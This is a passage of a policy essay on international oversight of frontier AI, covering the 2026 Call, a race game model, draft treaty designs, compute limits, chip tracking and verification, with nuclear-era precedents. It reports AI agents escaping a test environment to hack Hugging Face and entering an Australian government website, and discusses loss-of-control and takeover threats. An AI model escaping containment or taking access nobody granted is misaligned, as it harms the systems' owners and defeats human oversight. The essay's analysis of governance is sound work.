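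The Call had 22 signatories at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They were European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and 21 leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so press reports of 22 countries are slightly wrong. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

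The Call is milder than some of the coverage suggests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is non-binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The Call also doesn't say who would require the "mandatory" tests. Even the body the signatories want to explore might not amount to a global control scheme, because an institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold has less power than one that can stop the model. Stubb told Politico that he personally would like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report on the interview, says he left the form open so that doubts about the UN would not block the initiative. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown.

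The next day, in his last address to the General Assembly, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and a multilateral framework for managing AI risks under independent oversight, as Slodkowski (2026) reports in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*. He also wanted the leading countries to share information about risks and cooperate on testing. He compared the task to the Cold War, when nuclear rivals set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and manage escalation, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*.

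On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025. Amodei made the most specific requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he sought agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman said the most important decisions cannot be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, an OpenAI executive said before the meeting that he would urge governments to adopt benchmarks for AI capabilities and for companies' safeguards. Britain, France and China supported stronger rules or frameworks, while the United States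 opposed a global regulator.

The companies have a stake in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the current race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Countries without frontier developers also have a stake, since limits on those developers would affect them comparatively little.

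### Harm that crosses borders

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that Anthropic and Google have disclosed safety incidents of their own. While the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached public and non-public files (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Business Times).

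Hugging Face is based in New York, so the attack on it was largely an American matter, although Delangue told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to help fight off the agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. The Australian case is better evidence for the argument for international governance. Australia's parliament can regulate companies operating in Australia, but its inspectors have no right to enter a test environment in California, where precautions would have to start.

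Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, every country with an internet connection would be a victim. But this is one executive's forecast, and he acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

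Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a treaty is the wrong remedy. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thinks governments have lost control of the companies, not of the technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, he argues, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He says the EU and the United States could enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking now, and he expects that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the recklessness. Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, also wants every country to act immediately. His response to the September appeals, *Statement*, calls for measures including licences for AI systems, criminal liability for executives, and excluding companies from markets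 if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

National action is faster, but it has gaps. An agent can enter an Australian website even if its maker is barred from selling in Australia, so a market ban punishes the company without keeping the agent out. Hacking laws may also fit badly. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which both Australia and the United States have joined, requires states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access. If an agent breaks in on its own initiative, a prosecutor might struggle to show that anyone at the company intended it. Civil liability avoids some of that difficulty, but a foreign government would still need evidence that only the company holds.

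Both problems call for modest international governance. Without limiting how capable a model may be, governments could agree to report incidents to one another, preserve the evidence and hold developers liable for what their agents do abroad.

### Competition that discourages caution

News' *UN chief warns world cannot afford race to bottom on AI safety* (2026) quotes Guterres telling reporters that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety". The worry is that each competitor cuts back on testing because it expects the others to. The main competitors among states are the United States and China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief, especially among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins and everyone else loses.

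A small model with illustrative numbers shows when such a race makes sense for the racers. Two states, A and B, each choose between restraining their AI developers and racing. Each gets 5 if both restrain and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. Any race, by one state or both, also creates a probability p of a catastrophe that would lower each state's payoff by 100, so each state's expected payoff falls by 100p. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

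| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 1 − 100p, 8 − 100p |
| A races | 8 − 100p, 1 − 100p | 3 − 100p, 3 − 100p |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by restraining and 8 − 100p by racing, so racing is better for A when p is below 3 per cent. If B races, the danger exists whatever A does, and A gets 2 more by racing than by restraining.

When p is below 3 per cent, each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. At p = 1 per cent, both race and get 2 each, although each would get 5 if neither raced. Promises not to race won't fix this, because a state that breaks its promise while the other keeps its own gets 7. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for racing would fix it, but somebody would have to impose the penalty.

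When p is above 3 per cent, mutual restraint becomes stable. At p = 5 per cent, a lone racer gets only 3, so a state that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, which gets it 5. Mutual racing is also stable, because each state gets −2 but would get −4 if it stopped alone. Each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would.

The model also gives the amount of confidence required. Let q be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will restrain. Restraint gains A 100p − 3 if B restrains and costs A 2 if B races, so A should restrain when

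$$q(100p - 3) > 2(1 - q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{2}{100p - 1}$$

If p is 5 per cent, A needs to believe that B is at least 50 per cent likely to show restraint before it is worth A doing the same. If p is 10 per cent, a 22 per cent chance is enough. Each side needs less assurance as the shared danger grows, but it always needs some. That need is the argument for verification, which Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents as a way for the two countries to slow down together without naively trusting each other. Under the model, a cautious state has good reason to race if nobody can verify restraint.

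A critic could question the assumption that mutual restraint is worth more than mutual racing even when there is no danger, since a race might bring new medicines years earlier. If mutual racing were worth 7 to each state instead of 3, both would be better off racing unless p exceeded 2 per cent. Fist, Khan and colleagues take this kind of doubt seriously in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the Institute for Progress's count, asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Fist and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards automating that research, but less evidence that automation will greatly accelerate AI or create severe risks. They recommend preparing to slow down, though they are unsure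 that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harms.

The model also assumes that both governments agree about p. Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax", which puts it close to zero. If one government puts p at 1 per cent and the other at 10, the first will race, and the second, expecting this, will race too. Scientific assessments could therefore encourage restraint as much as treaties, provided governments believe them. But published estimates of the danger can't simply replace p. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years, but that figure covers the whole danger, and p is only the part that racing adds.

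Real competitors are rarely level. A state that is behind may expect restraint to keep it there and so value mutual restraint at 2, in which case racing alone is the better choice until p reaches 6 per cent. China has made roughly this complaint. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* calling his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Export controls may be wise for other reasons, but they make restraint less attractive to China, which Amodei wants to persuade.

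The model also makes cooperation look harder than it is by leaving out two things. First, it gives p the same value whether one state races or both do. If the second racer raised p by more than 2 percentage points, a state would do better to stay out of a race that the other had started. Second, the states choose only once. If they chose again every year, with p close to zero, a state that raced alone would gain 3 in the first year and lose 2 in each later year that the other raced in response, so two years of retaliation would more than cancel the gain. This argument is weaker if the first year's winner gets a lead that nobody can reverse, as the people who describe the contest as zero-sum believe.

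Companies do most of the racing to build advanced AI. A government can deal with the race among its own developers by holding them all to the same legal standard, without involving any other country. Only the race between developers in different countries needs international governance. Nobody has measured how much of the race that is, and a company can exaggerate it when arguing against domestic regulation.

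### Loss of control as a risk to every country

Bengio told the Council it faced a threat that "none can contain alone", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Unlike the argument from competition, this one applies even to states that don't want to race, because another country's carelessness can harm them however careful they are.

Suppose that ten countries each have an independent 1 per cent chance every year of losing control of a catastrophically dangerous system. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If one country halves its risk, the total falls only to 9.1 per cent, but if all ten do, it falls to 4.9 per cent. Each country's safety therefore depends much more on other countries' precautions than on its own, which is the usual reason for setting common standards.

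The real probabilities are unknown and may be far smaller. Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks the fears are overblown, and as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a capable system still needs access to accounts, money and machinery before it can do much. The 2026 incidents give some support to both sides. Agents got access that nobody gave them, which Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards are supposed to prevent, but the incidents don't show people permanently losing the ability to stop a system. Aguirre notes that Bengio's panel described current safeguards as "unravelling", which is a judgment about the trend rather than an estimate of how close a catastrophe is.

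Someone can accept the danger and still doubt that the response has to be global. According to the Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15 per cent. If only those two countries can build the most dangerous systems, an agreement between them would cover nearly all the risk, and involving 190 other governments would mainly slow it down. In the ten-country example, eight countries would have a risk close to zero.

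This objection is strong for the next few years but weakens as computing gets cheaper. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years, which almost any government could afford. By then, an agreement between two states would need many more members, who might resent rules they had no part in writing. Washington and Beijing might also give little weight to risks that fall mainly on other countries. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* suggests giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

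### Unequal access to expertise and benefits

Few governments can examine a frontier model themselves, because doing so takes specialists, computing capacity and the developer's cooperation, which are concentrated in a handful of places. Guterres told the General Assembly that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly decide the balance of power, and that this power is "highly concentrated". The Call asks governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

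A health ministry in Kenya, for instance, might have to decide whether hospitals can rely on an American model for diagnosis. It could trust the company, copy another country's decision or test the model itself. An international body could give it independent test results and train its staff to interpret them. The Korea Times suggests that middle powers pool their resources, because they want a say in the standards that shape their societies but lack the computing power to build rival frontier models.

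Countries can share expertise without controlling anyone, though, and control could make inequality worse. A cap on training compute would stop a newcomer from building what the United States and China already have. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty made a similar division permanent by recognising five nuclear-weapon states and requiring its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. In exchange, it offered them access to peaceful nuclear technology. A scheme that restricted AI would probably need a comparable bargain, which would be expensive for the leading countries.

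Some expertise is also dangerous to share. Someone who knows how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen also knows much about how to get that help from it. An international institution could publish its overall findings and keep such methods secret. Poorer countries would then have to trust the institution, as they now trust the model's developer, but the institution would not profit from the result.

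This argument is the most compatible with American policy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that it should focus on sharing best practices to build domestic capacity. Kenya could get its evaluators trained that way without any government agreeing to limit AI.

### One central body or several?

People who accept these arguments still disagree about whether to create a single institution. Stubb's comparison to the IAEA suggests he favours one. The Toda Peace Institute would give one body authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, working alongside regional organisations. The Korea Times calls for voluntary commitments to lead eventually to binding rules and an international enforcement body.

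The alternative to a central body is a set of overlapping institutions. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compares the two using the history of environmental, trade and security agreements. It gives two main reasons to be wary of a central body. Such a body can be slow to create and hard to change, so a poor design may last for decades. It also has to choose between strict rules, which put states off joining, and rules that every state will accept, which tend to be weak. Several smaller bodies can move at different speeds, and if one fails, the others keep working.

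Speed matters a lot in governing AI internationally. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, observes that many of the UN's processes date from the era of telegrams. A treaty negotiated over six years from 2020 would have been started before ChatGPT existed and come into force when autonomous agents were already in use, so its drafters would have had to guess what they were regulating.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp also see advantages in centralisation. A single body has more political weight, and small countries can more easily afford to send experts to one set of meetings than to five. It can also prevent forum shopping, in which a state or company chooses whichever institution has the weakest rules. They conclude that much depends on the design, and that getting stuck with an inadequate central body could be worse than keeping several. Their position is more cautious than a general preference for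 overlapping institutions, although people with that preference can use most of their evidence.

Different tasks can be governed in different ways. An agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons could build on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975. Cybersecurity agencies could exchange incident reports without waiting for a wider diplomatic agreement. Having a single body write the rules would help more with measurement. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark, so one company's warning cannot be compared with another's.

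Limits on an AI race are the hardest to divide among institutions because they must cover every serious competitor at once. InfoCom reports that Støre thinks the G7 and the G20 could be more focused forums than the UN. The G7 is a group of rich democracies that does not include China, so it could agree on tests and standards but could not give the United States any assurance about China's conduct. The G20 includes both countries. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and has promised to put AI at the centre of the agenda.

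## What would a global control scheme require, and could compliance be checked?

A global control scheme would need a limit on AI development, somebody to check that states comply, and a response when one doesn't. Governments could probably find most large data centres with existing methods and send inspectors inside. They cannot yet reliably confirm what the chips there are computing, and most proposed limits depend on that. A lower limit would be harder to check because many more sites could break it.

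### Designs with a central body

The lightest design would leave AI regulation to national governments and have an international body check those governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that states create an International AI Organization to certify countries whose laws and regulators meet agreed standards. National regulators would still inspect companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities in a similar way. Members would ban imports of goods that depend on an uncertified country's AI and could stop selling that country specialised chips.

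That penalty would put more pressure on a small exporting country than on the United States or China, whose markets most countries need. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could hold a certificate while its military trained any system it chose.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggests an international authority modelled on the IAEA. The authority could inspect AI systems itself, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards and restrict how they deploy a model. It would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing resources, and smaller developers would need no licence. The post doesn't explain who would run the authority or what would happen to a company that refused inspection. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not want to halt the development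 of superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, does want a halt. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that could last for decades. The main limits are in numbers of operations and chips, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a given system is superintelligent:

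- New training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Further training of models that predate the treaty would be illegal above 10²³ operations.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

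The ban on new training starts below the amount of computation used to train some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without a special exemption. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better chips, because either would let developers do more within the same limits.

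The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. A university in Kenya that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the consent of both countries.

A state that broke the treaty could face extra monitoring, the loss of its chips or economic sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, or those of a country that had never signed. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its larger clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

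### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten one another's AI projects without any treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence would fear for its survival, because the rival might lose control of the system or might keep control and use it. The government would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a rival that expects this has less reason to begin.

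Scher and colleagues cite precedents for the sabotage in support of their own treaty. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But China, unlike Iran, could threaten to do the same to American facilities.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI down without stopping it for good. If developers made their projects very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. A government could also attack a project that was far from superintelligence, because nobody can measure how close a project is. Deterrence doesn't need a central body, but it still depends on good information about what rivals are doing.

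| Design | Who decides | What is limited | Who inspects | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Member states, through a new organisation | Civilian AI, through minimum national standards | The organisation checks regulators, who check companies | Loss of certificate and trade |
| Inspectorate | An international authority | Projects above a capability or resource threshold | The authority | Not specified |
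| Draft treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | Large training runs, unmonitored clusters and some research | Treaty staff, plus American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force |
| Deterrence | Each state for itself | Any project that a rival finds threatening | National intelligence agencies | Sabotage or force |

### How a lower limit multiplies the sites

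The number of operations in a limit determines how large a cluster somebody would need to break it. On paper, an H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. In a day, one chip then does

$$4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{19}$$

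operations. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, which could mean 3,000 chips working for 97 days. A run of 10²⁴ takes a tenth of that, so 300 chips could finish it in the same time.

The table repeats the calculation for lower limits. It uses the 2025 price of H100s and counts the 700 watts each chip draws, but not the power for cooling and other equipment.

| Limit (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 97 days | Approximate cost of the chips | Power drawn by the chips |
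|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,000 | $94 million | 2.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 300 | $9.4 million | 210 kilowatts |
| 10²³ | 30 | $940,000 | 21 kilowatts |
| 10²² | 3 | $94,000 | 2.1 kilowatts |

Far more organisations can spend $9 million on chips than $94 million. Nobody has a complete list of the world's clusters, but Scher and colleagues assume that their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with a few giants and a great many small ones. The number of clusters with at least s chips is then

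$$N(s) = k\,s^{-\alpha}$$

where k sets the overall number and α describes how quickly clusters become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, dividing the limit by ten multiplies the number of sites by ten. An inspectorate with 100 sites to watch under a limit of 10²⁵ would have 1,000 under a limit of 10²⁴ and 10,000 under a limit of 10²³. If α is 0.5, each step multiplies the sites by about three. The first 100 sites would contain a large share of the world's chips, so each later inspection would cover much less computing power for a similar effort.

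A developer who trains for longer needs fewer chips. About 80 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a year, so inspectors who ignored every cluster below 300 chips would miss some that could break the limit. The draft treaty therefore sets its threshold at 16 chips, which would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which lets each chip do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

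### Declaring data centres and finding the hidden ones

Checking compliance would begin with each government declaring its data centres. The draft treaty gives members 120 days to register every covered cluster, with its location and the type and number of its chips, and requires an update at least every 90 days. The treaty's appendix sets a slower schedule, in which governments register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. Two years is more plausible than 120 days, but even that assumes considerable preparation before the treaty starts.

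Other states would then have to look for anything missing from the list. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find one with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. By the calculation above, 3,000 chips can reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months. A site that size could therefore cross the EU's threshold, ten times the treaty's limit, and still be too small to spot with confidence.

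False alarms would be a problem too. If foreign agencies wrongly suspected 1 per cent of 10,000 warehouses and factories in a country, they would have 100 innocent sites to rule out, but the treaty allows only 20 short-notice inspections in any one country each year.

### Tracking chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips because rogue data centres seem hard to detect. The concentrated supply chain makes tracking easier. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could record each AI chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. Under the draft treaty, owners would give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, and a broken chip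 would stay in the records until somebody certified its destruction.

Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Governments could check sales records and question suppliers, but smugglers don't publish records of their shipments. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 300 clusters, each able to perform 10²⁴ operations in 97 days.

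A chip could also help prove its location. A server at a known location sends it a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 300 kilometres away. A slower reply reveals less, because the chip may be distant or the network may be busy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method needs software on the chip, and owners who want to hide a chip's location have a strong reason not to install it.

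Tracking will get harder if chip production spreads. China is investing heavily in its own industry, and Ansari warns that manufacturing may no longer be concentrated by the time the mechanisms a treaty would need are ready.

### Sending inspectors in

Inspectors can visit data centres without any new technology, but occasional visits would not be enough at the largest sites, because 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. The draft treaty therefore provides for continuous monitoring at declared facilities, using people, cameras and sensors, and requires owners to switch off chips that nobody can monitor adequately.

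The treaty allows challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus. With only the United States and China on the council, each could veto an inspection of its own territory, and these are the two countries whose secret projects would matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired the procedure, has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of its council vote to stop it. The draft also lets both countries verify compliance independently, but spies and satellites cannot do everything an inspector inside the building can.

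*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These could provide some assurance with little preparation. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around these technical layers until substantial further research has been done. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed.

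### Confirming what a cluster is used for

The same chips can run an existing chatbot or train its successor, so counting them does not show whether a state is keeping to a training limit. One approach is to audit a data centre's computing the way accountants audit a company's money. The operator declares and records each job. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on machines they trust and compare the results. They also check that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done.

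A forbidden training run is harder to detect in a larger data centre. In 30 days, 10,000 H100 chips can do about 10²⁵ useful operations. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would be a tenth of that total, and inspectors who could account for 95 per cent of the work would notice the gap. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would be only 1 per cent of the month's work, so an error of 2 per cent could hide it. A low limit therefore requires more precise accounting at the largest sites, as well as visits to many more small ones.

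Power readings could help fill the gaps in the accounts. According to Ansari, software has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests on ten types of model, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade detection. In April 2026 Ansari could find no published study of how often power readings alone produce false alarms.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) tests three rules for recognising training on five-minute power traces generated from equations. All three rules mistook five other kinds of work for training in at least 97 per cent of the traces. Those workloads were chosen to resemble training, so the result does not show how often the rules would fail in an ordinary data centre. Still, a suspicious reading can justify an inspection but can't prove a violation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the work an operator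 declares with the electric current an individual chip draws. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200 in a laboratory, where conditions are very different from a training run on thousands of chips.

Another method is to record everything that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes that the inspecting side keep a time-stamped hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.

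*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which a cluster's operator would later have to show that its declared jobs produce traffic matching the recorded fingerprints. The main advantage is that the two sides would not need to agree on a chip they both trust. The method would provide evidence about what a cluster did, but someone would still have to decide whether the treaty allows it.

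The most direct solution would be a chip that counts its own operations and reports them securely. Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use, and finds that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. Some of the ratings are:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, export controls |
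| Near-term | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires research | Secure counting of operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a training run only when several governments approve it |

Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues think adding such mechanisms to existing chips could be quicker. Ansari argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave marks an inspector could find, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use, so chips would not have to withstand every attack by a state with a good laboratory.

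None of this hardware would detect forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and monitor where they work. But a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers could easily escape notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could also abuse a system for tracking researchers, but they consider an unchecked race more likely to concentrate power. OpenAI's warning about global surveillance applies more to this part of the treaty than to the inspection of data centres.

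### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments have tried before to agree on international control of a dangerous technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

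The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and work out the controls afterwards, while keeping the veto. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own weapons programme while the Americans still had their bombs. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin was already determined to build a bomb and the United States kept testing bombs during the negotiations.

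The draft AI treaty gives both leading powers a veto. This avoids the dispute over the veto in Baruch's plan, but it also lets either power block an inspection of itself. The treaty does less to address the order of concessions. Both countries would stop large training runs at the same time, but each could keep using the models it already had. If American models were better when the runs stopped, China would be agreeing to stay behind, much as the Soviet Union would have done by accepting Baruch's plan in 1946.

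### What nuclear inspectors can count

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Baruch wanted and doesn't own nuclear plants. Under the non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks that none has gone missing. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. In the illustration above, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would already mean 1,000 sites.

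Uranium and plutonium suit this kind of checking because inspectors can weigh and sample them, and nobody can copy them. Chips are also physical objects, but an AI treaty would limit what they compute, and a thief can copy a finished model in minutes. Nuclear accounting is also harder at large scale. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while a large reprocessing plant can handle eight tonnes a year. A 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, which is one reason inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

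The agency has been less successful at detecting nuclear activities that states did not declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors checked Iraq's declared material and missed a secret weapons programme. States then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. North Korea left the agency in 1994, expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to Quartz, the agency's head said in 2019 that it was struggling to keep up with inspections because of budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology.

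The non-proliferation treaty also never required the United States or the Soviet Union to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. They checked each other through bilateral treaties, which are a closer precedent for an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could station inspectors outside one of the other's former missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors weighed and sometimes X-rayed departing vehicles but could not enter the factory. This worked because a missile is too big to hide in a small vehicle. An inspector outside a data centre could measure its power use and network traffic but would see nothing as revealing as a missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of a breach that began after those inspections had ended.

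### Treaties that were hard to check

States have sometimes set limits according to what they could detect. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were harder to identify from a distance. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. They then argued for years over whether seismic readings showed Soviet tests above that limit, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, after they agreed on ways to measure explosions at the test site. An AI treaty could likewise start with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, which far fewer sites could exceed than a lower limit. But this would also allow more capable models, including some that supporters of a halt consider too dangerous to build.

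The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate to check compliance. Members review it every five years and exchange information voluntarily. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft because it thought inspections would miss cheating and expose commercial and defence secrets. Biological work resembles small-scale AI development in being hard to check, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

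The Biological Weapons Convention has probably discouraged some states, and hardly any government now openly defends biological weapons. But the Soviet Union, which helped write the convention, secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. The clearest early account of the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force.

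## Why have national governments refused a global control scheme?

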